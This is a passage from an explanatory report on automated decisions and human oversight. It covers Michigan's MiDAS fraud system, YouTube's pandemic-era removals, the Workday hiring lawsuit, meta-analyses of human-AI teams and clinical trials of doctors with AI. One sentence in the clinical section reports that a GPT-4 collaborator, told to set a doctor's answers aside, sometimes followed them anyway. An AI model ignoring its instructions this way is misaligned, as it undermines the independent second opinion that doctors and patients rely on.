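The gap between 85 and 44 per cent may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups, rather than the effect of a human check. The cases in the second group had staff involvement and contact with the claimant, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Claimants who can be reached and asked about a payment may differ in many ways from those who never reply. The agency also seems to have changed how it sorted cases. In May it reported roughly 28,000 cases with staff involvement, and by August it reported 22,589 that had gone to an investigator.

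A second difficulty is that the review covered only people who had received a fraud penalty, so the figures leave out anyone an investigator cleared. They are therefore consistent with investigators catching most of the false accusations or none of them. If the two groups started out alike, with 85 false accusations in every 100, and investigators confirmed all 15 true ones, they would have had to clear about 73 of the 85 false ones (86 per cent) to end up with 44 per cent false. But if the software referred only its better-founded cases to investigators, and 44 per cent of those were false, the investigators could have cleared nobody and produced the same final figure.

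The investigators also seem to have worked with the same bad rule. In 72 per cent of the reversals announced in May 2017, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a three-month quarter, which made the person appear to have worked in weeks for which they had claimed no wages. This was Robodebt's mistake on a shorter timescale, but here it happened with staff involved. After the US Department of Labor disallowed the practice, the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. These breakdowns were often hard to get, so some of the reversed findings may have been correct.

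The lack of a human check probably mattered more in Michigan than in Australia, because fraud depends on intention. Quarterly wage records can show that a claimant was overpaid, but someone has to ask the claimant to find out whether they lied or misunderstood a form. In another 15 per cent of the reversals in the staff group, the agency had reached the claimant and got new information, which suggests that the earlier contact was often inadequate.

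Money may also have mattered. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that penalties and interest went into a fund that grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million five years later, and that legislators had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. An agency in that position has little financial reason to look for false accusations. This doesn't show that anyone tolerated errors on purpose, but hiring more investigators would not have removed the incentive.

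Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015. Trained staff now make them, contacting the claimant or the employer when they need more information. A federal court settlement made these practices binding, according to *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), and the state began refunding $20.8 million. In January 2024, a Michigan court approved another $20 million for about 3,000 people.

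Staff decisions were not reliably right either. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41 per cent of cases. This period began just after the switch to staff, although some appeals probably concerned older decisions. People who appeal also tend to have stronger cases than those who don't, and they often bring new facts to the hearing.

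### YouTube in spring 2020

YouTube normally uses software to find videos that may break its rules and people to judge them. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, it sent many of its reviewers home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company then let the software remove more videos without review, knowing that some of them would be harmless. Limiting enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online.

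YouTube removed 11,401,696 videos between April and June 2020, up from 8,988,500 in the same months of 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020). YouTube said the total was more than double the previous quarter's, which would put the earlier figure at roughly 6 million. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the number of appeals and reinstatements.

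| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | roughly 6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | about 0.7% | 1.4% |

Reinstatements doubled both as a share of appeals, to about half, and as a share of removals, to 1.4 per cent, but neither figure is the error rate. The share of appeals overstates it, because people who know that they broke the rules have little reason to appeal. The share of removals understates it, because some people never appeal even though their video was harmless. If the people who handled the appeals judged them correctly, the true error rate in the second quarter was at least 1.4 per cent and could have been much higher.

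YouTube's description of its usual process suggests that the rate may have been higher. YouTube said that reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by its software in a normal quarter. If in spring 2020 the software removed even one million videos that reviewers would have cleared, appeals restored fewer than one in six of them.

The share of removals that were appealed hardly changed, staying just under 3 per cent. This is a little surprising if many more people had good grounds to complain. One possible explanation is that YouTube mostly stopped issuing "strikes", the warnings that can eventually lead to a user losing their channel, for videos it removed without human review. Losing a video without a strike may not have seemed worth an appeal. YouTube also put extra staff on appeals to handle them quickly. The quarters should be compared with caution, because Google's *YouTube Community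 Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that YouTube changed how it counts appeals in June 2020.

Having fewer reviewers may not fully explain why the errors in the table doubled, because YouTube also became more willing to remove a video when in doubt. Telling a full staff of reviewers to take down anything doubtful would also have increased wrongful removals. YouTube's change was deliberate and went furthest in sensitive areas, where the company said it accepted lower accuracy. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

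Still, the two changes were connected. With enough reviewers, YouTube could let its software flag a very wide range of videos because people would clear the harmless ones. Without enough reviewers, it had to accept less coverage or less accuracy. Whether it chose badly depends on how many harmful videos it would otherwise have left up, and on how much worse it is to leave up a harmful video than to remove a harmless one. The figures don't measure the first, and the second is a value judgement, like the one the benefits office faced in weighing refusals against overpayments.

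The harm to each person was usually much smaller than in Australia or Michigan, and it didn't take a lawsuit or inquiry to uncover it. YouTube announced the change in advance and published the figures a few months later. As reviewers became able to return, YouTube assigned them where it thought they would have the most effect.

### Mobley v. Workday

A US lawsuit may show what happens when a machine-learning model takes over a recruiter's first reading of a CV, though no court has found that this happened. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening tools, and that every application failed. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its tools learned from biased data and discriminated by race, age and disability.

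The main evidence that no person was involved is the timing. Mobley says he applied for one customer service job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that such emails in the middle of the night supported a "plausible inference" that the decision was automated. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge must accept the plaintiff's factual claims as true and decide only whether they could support a valid case.

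A rejection at night also doesn't show which kind of software produced it. An employer that requires a certain licence might quickly and automatically reject everyone who ticks "no", without using a learned model. Lin made a similar distinction in a later ruling, the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). She wrote that if Workday's software merely applied criteria the employer had chosen, it would be no different from a spreadsheet, and Workday would not be liable as the employer's agent.

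That ruling allowed lawyers to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Applicants qualify if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and the result reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with those in the job advertisement and gives the employer a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that the tool does not recommend or screen out anybody. Lin replied that Mobley's case doesn't depend on automatic rejection, because he alleges that the AI takes part in the decision. The AI would do so if, for example, a recruiter saw a "low" rating and moved on to the next candidate.

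Workday denies the allegations. In a statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, it said that its tools don't make hiring decisions, that customers keep full control, and that the technology looks only at qualifications. Lin has dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving the claim that the software had an unequal effect, regardless of intent. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* describes one plaintiff's allegation that hiring algorithms can detect signs of illness, such as periods of medical leave, and screen people out on that basis.

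More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to refuse permission for other class claims that could cover millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If the comparison holds up, it would weaken the case considerably by suggesting that the applicants would have fared just as badly without the AI. But it rests on applicants' own accounts, and similar complaints don't prove similar rejection rates. Workday also says that most of its customers have never used the skills-matching tool, according to Infobae's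 *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Lin has scheduled a hearing for 9 March 2027.

The court may therefore never have to decide whether a human check was missing. Older applicants could have suffered the same harm with a human in the loop if the software gave them lower ratings and recruiters followed those ratings. The harm may also have begun with human judgement, because the complaint partly suggests that recruiters preferred younger people and the software learned from their choices.

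In May 2026, US judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the government had acted unlawfully and unconstitutionally in ending more than 1,400 humanities grants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). Officials had used ChatGPT, a generative AI tool, to help choose which grants to end, and Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) reports that McMahon strongly criticised how they used it. Because officials took part, this is a weaker example of an AI-only decision. So is the dispute over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how much care patients need after leaving hospital, because people were also involved.

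### How the harm spreads

These systems were attractive because they could handle a large volume of cases. MiDAS produced about 1,800 fraud findings a month that no investigator looked at. If each finding took two hours to review and an investigator worked 150 hours a month, the agency would have needed about 24 more investigators. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, they would have cost about $4.4 million over the whole period, less than a quarter of the 2024 settlement. They would not have prevented all of the false findings, since the agency's existing investigators missed many. But even a small team could have noticed within weeks that many claimants had a reasonable explanation.

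When a system applies one bad rule to every case, it can make thousands of bad decisions. By May 2017, averaging had accounted for roughly 4,900 of the reversals in Michigan's staff group. In hiring, the worry is that if many employers buy the same model, it could underrate the same applicant at every one of them, whereas an applicant whom one recruiter dislikes may still impress the next. Workday disputes this, saying that different companies built its tools and that each customer configures them separately.

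One advantage of uniform mistakes is that an organisation can often correct them together once it admits them. Australia made a single decision to cancel every debt based on averaging. If thousands of caseworkers had each made different mistakes, somebody would have had to reopen every file.

Poor notice keeps people from correcting errors they could easily explain. Some Australians could not respond to the Robodebt letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia. The scheme had markers to identify vulnerable people who needed extra help or should have been excluded, but officials applied them inconsistently and they often lapsed. Job applicants may get even less notice. Employers rarely say in a rejection email whether software scored the application, and applicants who don't know about a score can hardly object to it. The data that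 could settle the matter are on Workday's servers, but Workday's contracts with customers restrict its access to the data without a court order.

Only a small share of the people affected appeal. In Michigan, appeals settled 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, while 62,784 went unchallenged, so only about 7 per cent of the findings came before a judge. Some people presumably accepted the finding, and others may not have known how to fight it or may have thought it hopeless. The review later reversed about 44,000 of the unchallenged findings, so an agency manager who took silence for agreement would have wrongly counted those as correct.

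## Do human-AI teams outperform AI alone in experiments?

Unlike Michigan's figures, which could not show how much an investigator's check helped, experiments can compare the scores of people, an AI system and people with the AI's help on the same task. Vaccaro and colleagues have pooled such experiments twice, in 2024 for mostly older kinds of AI and in October 2026 for generative AI. Both times, human-AI teams did better on average than people alone, but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

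### Hedges' g in plain words

The experiments measured different things, such as correct answers, the quality of a summary or the time a task took. To pool the results, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each one into Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores, divided by how much individual scores typically vary, with a small correction for experiments with few participants.

Suppose caseworkers get 70 claims in 100 right on average without AI and 76 with it. If individual scores typically differ from the average by 10 claims, g is 6/10, or 0.6, but if they differ by 20, g is only 0.3. A g of zero means the team did as well as the baseline, and a negative g means it did worse. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

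If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means that the average person with AI does better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But g doesn't convert directly into a number of mistakes. A g of −0.23 could mean one extra wrong decision or five in every 100, depending on how much the scores vary.

### The 2024 results

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept only those that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These papers described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments tested several conditions.

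| Comparisons | Number | Team against human alone | Team against AI alone | Team against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| Human stronger alone | 121 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 0.46 |
| Deciding | 336 | 0.65 | 0.22 | −0.27 |
| Creating | 34 | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.19 |

(When AI is stronger, the last two columns use the same baseline, yet they differ slightly because Vaccaro and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each.)

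*When humans and AI work best together*, an MIT Sloan article about the study, reports that human-AI teams did not do better than AI alone. In the direct comparison, the teams were ahead by 0.30, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.62, so the true average difference could be zero. The figure of −0.23 comes from a harder test, which compared the team with the better performer in each experiment, the human or the AI alone.

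The cases where AI outperformed people are the most relevant to an organisation considering an AI-only system. In those cases, human-AI teams did much better than people alone but worse than AI alone. Where AI does worse than its staff, an organisation might still use AI alone to save money, but not to improve accuracy.

The overall average also depends on which tasks researchers chose. AI was stronger in about two thirds of the comparisons and humans were stronger in the rest. Weighting the two groups of comparisons in that proportion gives an average of −0.21, close to the published −0.23. If AI and humans had each been stronger in half of the comparisons, the same calculation would give −0.04.

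Most of the experiments involved decisions, in which people chose between options or gave a number. A few involved creation, in which people produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Teams seemed to do better at creation tasks than either humans or AI alone, but with only 34 effect sizes this result was not statistically significant. The difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant.

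Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines insight, which people supply, with routine filling-in that AI can do well. In most decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person had the final say. On creative tasks, teams beat AI alone by much more than they beat people alone, so the AI of those years was probably the weaker partner. Part of the advantage of creative tasks may therefore have a simpler explanation, which is that teams do well when the human is stronger.

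### Hotel reviews and bird images

Vaccaro and colleagues explain why it matters whether the human or the AI is stronger using an experiment from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). Cabrera, Perer and Hong recruited 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and randomly gave each person one of three tasks: judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, identifying birds from photographs, or labelling satellite images. Everyone had 30 items.

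Cabrera and colleagues simulated the AI, fixing its answers so that it got 22 of the 30 items (73 per cent) right in every task, though they told participants that it was 90 per cent accurate. The tasks are unusually easy to compare because the AI's accuracy stayed the same while the participants' accuracy varied.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
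| Bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Satellite images | 73% | about 90% | No significant change |

With the birds, the team got 27 of 30 right on average, so people must have corrected at least five of the AI's eight errors. With the hotel reviews, the team got about 21 right, one fewer than the AI, so people introduced more errors than they corrected.

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds may notice that the AI has named the wrong woodpecker, but people who can barely tell fake reviews from genuine ones have little to go on when the AI disagrees with them. Knowing when to trust the AI matters because people made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review.

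The experiment supports the hypothesis less clearly than the three percentages for each task suggest. The team scores of 69 and 90 per cent seem to come from participants who also got warnings about the AI's weak spots, such as two bird species it often confused. Participants who saw only the AI's answers did not do significantly better than people alone in either task. On one pair of woodpeckers they did worse, so knowing about birds was apparently not enough without the warnings.

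The satellite task also fits the hypothesis poorly, because people gained nothing overall even though they were much better than the AI at it. Cabrera and colleagues think there was little room for improvement. Participants found the AI's errors in its weak areas without prompting, but they could probably have labelled those images correctly on their own.

Participants in the hotel task could have beaten the AI by using the warnings, without any skill at spotting fakes. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary reviews, two of five very short ones and one of five with many exclamation marks, or 22 of 30 in total. Since every review was either genuine or fake, a participant who accepted the AI's answers on the ordinary reviews and reversed them on the others would have got 26 right (19 + 3 + 4), or 87 per cent. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the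 AI even when warned that it was probably wrong.

### What a team needs in order to beat both

The error formula showed that review adds less as AI improves, so part of the 2024 pattern would appear even if people judged weak and strong AI equally well. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) goes beyond averages by counting how often the person, the AI and the team are each right on the same case.

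If the team always goes along when the person and the AI agree, only their disagreements matter. In the earlier benefits example, caseworkers alone decided 70 claims in 100 correctly, the AI decided 85 and the team decided 80. Suppose the correct answers were distributed like this:

| Who is right before they combine their answers | Claims |
|---|---|
| Both | 60 |
| Only the caseworker | 10 |
| Only the AI | 25 |
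| Neither | 5 |

The caseworkers and the AI disagree on 35 claims. A caseworker who always sided with the AI would get 25 of these right, for a total of 85 correct decisions. The team has to choose correctly in at least 26 of the disagreements to beat the AI, but in only 11 to beat the caseworkers alone.

If caseworkers tossed a coin over each disagreement, they would settle 17 or 18 of them correctly and bring the total to about 78. The office could therefore report augmentation even if its caseworkers had no idea when the AI was wrong. Synergy requires them to know something about the individual claim. A caseworker who knows only that she is right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 85 per cent does best by always deferring to the AI, which produces exactly the AI's score.

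Campagner and colleagues also analysed seven clinical case studies and describe a "dominance trap", in which an AI's large advantage over people can discourage them from correcting it. This fits the 2024 pattern, but explains it more by people giving up on their own judgement than by that judgement being poor. In their data, synergy could still occur despite some automation bias, as long as the person and the AI tended to make different mistakes.

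### Generative AI

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the 2024 figures come mostly from systems that sort cases into categories and may not apply to work with current AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues therefore pooled experiments with generative AI, hardly any of which had been in the earlier review.

| | 2024 review | 2026 *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
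| Team against human alone | 0.64 (370 effect sizes) | 0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |
| When the AI gave explanations | No significant difference | More augmentation |
| When people and AI did separate parts of the work | No significant difference | More augmentation and more synergy |

The fall from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that teams have become worse, because the uncertainty ranges overlap and the newer figure would be −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. But it does count against the idea that better AI would produce synergy without better ways of working together. In the 2024 review, the average rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in the first half of 2023. If that trend had continued, experiments would show clear synergy by now.

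AI again helped people most on tasks where it was stronger alone. Generative AI clearly outperformed people in decision tasks, while the two performed about equally well in creation tasks. If models keep improving faster than people do, this pattern suggests there will be more augmentation and less synergy. Because peer review takes time, many of the 420 papers probably tested models that newer ones have since surpassed.

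### Explanations and division of labour

Researchers have put a lot of work into making AI explain its answers, but in the 2024 review, explanations made almost no difference to team performance. Compared with the better of the human or the AI working alone, teams had an effect size of −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might give explanations less attention.

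In *AutoAnalysis*, explanations were associated with more augmentation (p = 0.002, so a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance alone). Vaccaro and colleagues don't report a similar gain in synergy. Generative AI may give more useful explanations than older software did, or the explanations may only have made people follow the AI more often. Cabrera and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations increased people's reliance on AI whether it was right or wrong. Where the AI outperforms people, following it more often will usually raise their scores without helping them find its mistakes.

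In a division of labour, people and AI do separate parts of the task instead of both making the whole decision. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had fixed such a division in advance. Their average effect size, comparing the team with the better of people alone or AI alone, was 0.22, compared with −0.24 for all the others. But the 0.22 is based on just four effect sizes, so the true figure could lie anywhere from −0.42 to 0.87. In two of the three experiments, the teams outperformed both people alone and AI alone. In the third, people who edited AI-written summaries produced slightly worse results than people who wrote their own.

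*AutoAnalysis* strengthens the case for dividing the work, which now has a statistically significant association with both augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031). The result for synergy is still fairly fragile because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. On average, 20 tests on pure noise would produce about one p-value below 0.05.

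The link between dividing work and team success may also not be causal. Researchers who plan a division of labour may choose tasks that split easily, or know beforehand what the AI does well. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and want controlled experiments to test the findings.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a classroom experiment in which 69 participants played a game where they ordered stock without knowing future demand. Each participant worked in three different ways, and the researchers randomised which product was paired with each way of working. A standard ordering formula was available throughout, and the AI, a language model, could use or overrule it. Higher scores mean more profit.

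| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Person, with the formula | 0.466 |
| AI, with the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, after reading the AI's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |
| AI, with guidance from a person every four rounds | 0.464 |

People who made the final decision after reading the AI's advice beat the AI alone, even though the AI alone had done slightly better than people without it. They tended to step in when the AI misread the situation, for instance when it failed to detect that a delivery had been lost. When people could only give occasional guidance, the advantage disappeared. Because the participants and the AI were the same under both arrangements, this is better evidence that the arrangement matters than a comparison across unrelated experiments. However, the evidence comes from one game, and the orders had no consequences outside the classroom.

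### How far the averages can be trusted

Results vary widely between experiments. In the 2024 review, 97.7 per cent of the variation in synergy came from real differences between the underlying effects, and the rest from chance differences between samples of people. If those effects follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie between −1.3 and 0.9, so the average of −0.23 predicts very little about a particular workplace. Teams beat both people alone and AI alone in 140 (44 per cent) of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy in decision tasks, so the average does not prove that human review fails.

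Laboratory tasks also differ from office work. Participants often have little training, see a few dozen cases and lose nothing if they are wrong. In *AutoAnalysis*, people recruited through online job marketplaces benefited less from AI than other participants, so their results may understate what trained staff would gain. Practice may also matter. In the hotel task, participants who got warnings improved by about 0.6 percentage points with each review they judged, and the experiment stopped after 30 reviews. But a caseworker may check a system less carefully in her second year with it than in her first week, and a short experiment will not show that either.

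Only 54 of the 451 newer experiments in *AutoAnalysis* also measured the AI alone. The others show whether AI helps people, but not whether human-AI teams outperform AI alone. Researchers who measure the AI alone may choose different tasks than other researchers do, such as tasks with a clear right answer that software can attempt unaided.

Even the gain over people alone may be smaller than it looks. In both reviews, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Tests for the same problem in the synergy results found no clear signs of it.

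AI agents did most of the work for *AutoAnalysis*. OpenAI's models screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. They also had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 audit samples of 30. Claude agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions made after full reading, and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

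The audit found no errors in 30 papers, which is reassuring, but by the earlier rule of thumb up to 10 per cent of the 420 papers, or about 40, could still contain wrong figures. This also assumes that the auditing model reliably detects errors. The best reason to trust the overall result is probably that it agrees with the 2024 review, for which people read the papers and extracted the numbers.

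### Rare, severe errors

One reviewer of the 2024 paper objected to the whole approach, according to the *Peer Review Information* that Nature Human Behaviour published with it. The reviewer argued that organisations insist on human involvement in bail decisions and radiology because they worry about unusual cases, which average performance does not capture. AI could be more accurate overall and still make a few disastrous mistakes that any person would have stopped.

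Vaccaro and colleagues accepted in the published paper that it may be worth including people who lower average performance if they reduce the number of rare but very harmful errors. They recommend scores that account for how serious each kind of error is.

Most of these experiments are too small to show whether people catch rare, disastrous errors. If 25 people judge 30 items each, they make 750 judgements, and an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases would usually come up once or not at all. The pooled results therefore don't refute the argument for human review, but they don't support it either, since nobody has shown that people who make ordinary decisions worse are good at catching disastrous ones.

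### When AI alone is not an option

Despite the negative average, augmentation is a useful goal where law or safety rules out AI-only decisions. In those cases, a gain of 0.53 or 0.64 over unaided caseworkers is well worth having.

This reply supports giving AI to caseworkers, but it doesn't show that caseworkers protect claimants from AI. Another Nature Human Behaviour reviewer said that a stronger AI improving a weaker person's performance is much like what Google or a word processor does for its users, and doubted that "synergy" was the right word for it. Vaccaro and colleagues had called this "weak synergy" and renamed it "augmentation" at the reviewer's suggestion.

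An office that is free to use AI alone might still keep its caseworkers for reasons other than accuracy. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue that an evaluation should also cover whether somebody can trace who contributed what to a decision, and whether people keep real control or merely rubber-stamp the output. An office that keeps a less accurate team for these reasons should check that its decisions are traceable and that its caseworkers have real control.

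In the MIT Sloan article, Malone rejects the conclusion that companies should give up on collaboration. Vaccaro recommends randomised comparisons of people, AI and the two together, because organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have. The benefits office could run such a comparison even if the law forbids AI-only refusals. It would record what the AI would have decided on each claim, without sending that decision to the claimant, and later have experienced staff investigate a random sample of claims to find out which decisions were right.

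## Do doctors working with AI do better than AI alone?

Medical researchers have already run comparisons much like the one Vaccaro recommends. In several trials, doctors without AI, doctors with an AI system and the AI system alone worked on the same kind of written case. The doctors with AI never scored higher than the AI alone, though they came close in two trials. AI clearly helped in much larger breast screening trials with real patients. But those trials compared AI-supported reading with reading by two humans, so they can't show whether the humans improved on the AI.

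### Diagnosis with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American doctors at the end of 2023. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases, which gave a real patient's history, examination and laboratory results. All the doctors could use their usual reference works and search engines, and a random half could also use GPT-4, the language model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, picked the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing who had written them.

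The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

The doctors may not have known how to get good answers out of GPT-4. Goh and colleagues had refined their instructions over several attempts for the test of GPT-4 alone, but the doctors wrote their own, and 5 of the 25 doctors with access to the chatbot had never used it before.

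The score of 92 per cent is also uncertain. It comes from three runs on six cases, or 18 answers, and GPT-4's true lead over the unaided doctors could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The final diagnosis earned at most 2 of the 19 points for each case, and the rest went to the alternative diagnoses, the evidence and the next steps, so the score does not mean that GPT-4 diagnosed 92 per cent of the patients correctly. This marking may favour a system that can write a full list of findings in seconds over a doctor who spends about nine minutes on a case.

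### Treatment decisions

Treatment decisions often have no single right answer. If a scan shows a large mass in a patient's lung, the doctor could order a biopsy at once or take more images first, and the better choice may depend on whether the patient tends to miss appointments. In 2025 much of the same team published a follow-up trial with five cases of this kind. Cohen's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes the trial's three groups: 46 doctors with a chatbot, 46 doctors with only web searches and medical references, and the chatbot alone.

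In a table published with *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment article in Nature Medicine, the doctors without the chatbot scored 35.7 per cent, those with it 43.0 and the chatbot alone 43.7. This time the doctors with AI roughly matched the AI alone. Every group scored below 50 per cent, so the doctors had plenty of room to add what the chatbot had missed, but on average they gained no more points than they lost. Jonathan Chen, one of the trial's senior researchers, had said for years that a person with a computer would do better than either alone. He told Cohen that, given the result, the idea needed more critical thought.

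In a third trial from the same table, McDuff and colleagues (2025) used 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a Google model that they had trained further for medicine. Twenty doctors listed up to ten possible diagnoses for each case they were given. The right diagnosis was on their lists in 44.4 per cent of cases without the model's help and 51.7 per cent with it, and on the model's own lists in 59.1 per cent. The model's help therefore closed about half of the gap between the doctors and the model alone.

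### A chatbot set up for collaboration

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better way of working together would close the gap. The trial again used GPT-4, with the same six cases and marking as the first trial, but gave it detailed instructions on how to collaborate. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case. The system then set out where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. The doctor could discuss the case with it before submitting a final answer.

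The 70 doctors were split into two groups. The "first opinion" group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The "second opinion" group answered using ordinary resources, pasted their answers and the case into the system, and then revised their answers. The first group scored 85 per cent on average and the second 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for doctors without AI.

The trial's abstract reports a score of 90 per cent for the AI alone, but the detailed results show an average of 87 per cent and a median of 89.5. The doctors' scores are averages, so 87 is the fairer comparison, and it puts the AI two points ahead of the doctors who saw its opinion first. This difference was not statistically significant, but the figure for the AI alone is based on 30 answers, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of a few points in either direction.

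| Trial | Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, medians | Diagnosis, 6 cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Follow-up trial (2025) | Treatment, 5 cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues | Ten possible diagnoses, 302 cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett and colleagues, averages | Diagnosis, 6 cases | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |

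Three of the four trials found augmentation and none found synergy, the same pattern as in the pooled experiments.

Everett and colleagues credit the improvement since the first trial to the design of the collaboration, because the AI's own score had hardly changed. That is plausible, but the doctors were different too. In the first trial, 16 per cent used the chatbot every week, while in the new trial 39 per cent used generative AI every week. The 75 per cent figure comes from the second-opinion group's first answers, so some of that group's rise to 82 per cent could come from looking at each case twice, though this can't explain the other group's 85 per cent.

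In the second-opinion group, the AI checked the doctor, the reverse of the arrangement in the benefits office. After the doctor read the AI's analysis, the part of the score for the final diagnosis and next steps went up in 52 cases and down in 12. That ratio is good if all the changes matter equally, but Everett and colleagues point out that nobody has yet estimated how serious the deteriorations would be for patients.

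The second opinion was also less independent than it appeared. The AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases when the doctor answered first, but in only 3 per cent when the AI did. The AI was instructed to set the doctor's answers aside, but sometimes followed those answers anyway. A doctor who takes such agreement as confirmation is double-counting, as in Amin and colleagues' model, except that here the AI took the shared error from the doctor.

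### Emergency patients

These trials used models that their makers have since replaced. In *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) tested a later model, OpenAI's o1, in six experiments. The best known used the records of 76 real patients at a Boston hospital. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* explains that o1 and the doctors got the same text about each new arrival, which included vital signs, basic details and a nurse's note. The AI named the right diagnosis or something very close in 67 per cent of cases, and the doctors did so in 50 to 55 per cent. With more detailed information, the AI reached 82 per cent and the doctors 70 to 79 per cent.

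The AI's lead was thus largest when the least information was available. In one case, doctors thought the medication was failing for a patient with a blood clot in the lungs. The AI correctly suggested lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body.

The experiment did not test doctors using o1, so it shows that o1 beat unaided doctors on this task, but not whether a doctor would have improved o1's answers. In principle a doctor could have improved many of them, because o1 was wrong about a third of the new arrivals. It also worked only from text, while an emergency doctor can see that a patient is grey and sweating.

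In a separate experiment on treatment decisions, o1 scored 89 per cent and doctors 34 per cent. The chatbot in the 2025 trial had scored 43.7 per cent on a similar task. When AI improves this much, the finding that doctors with a chatbot can match the chatbot alone soon goes out of date, and researchers have to test doctors again with the new model.

### AI and one or two radiologists

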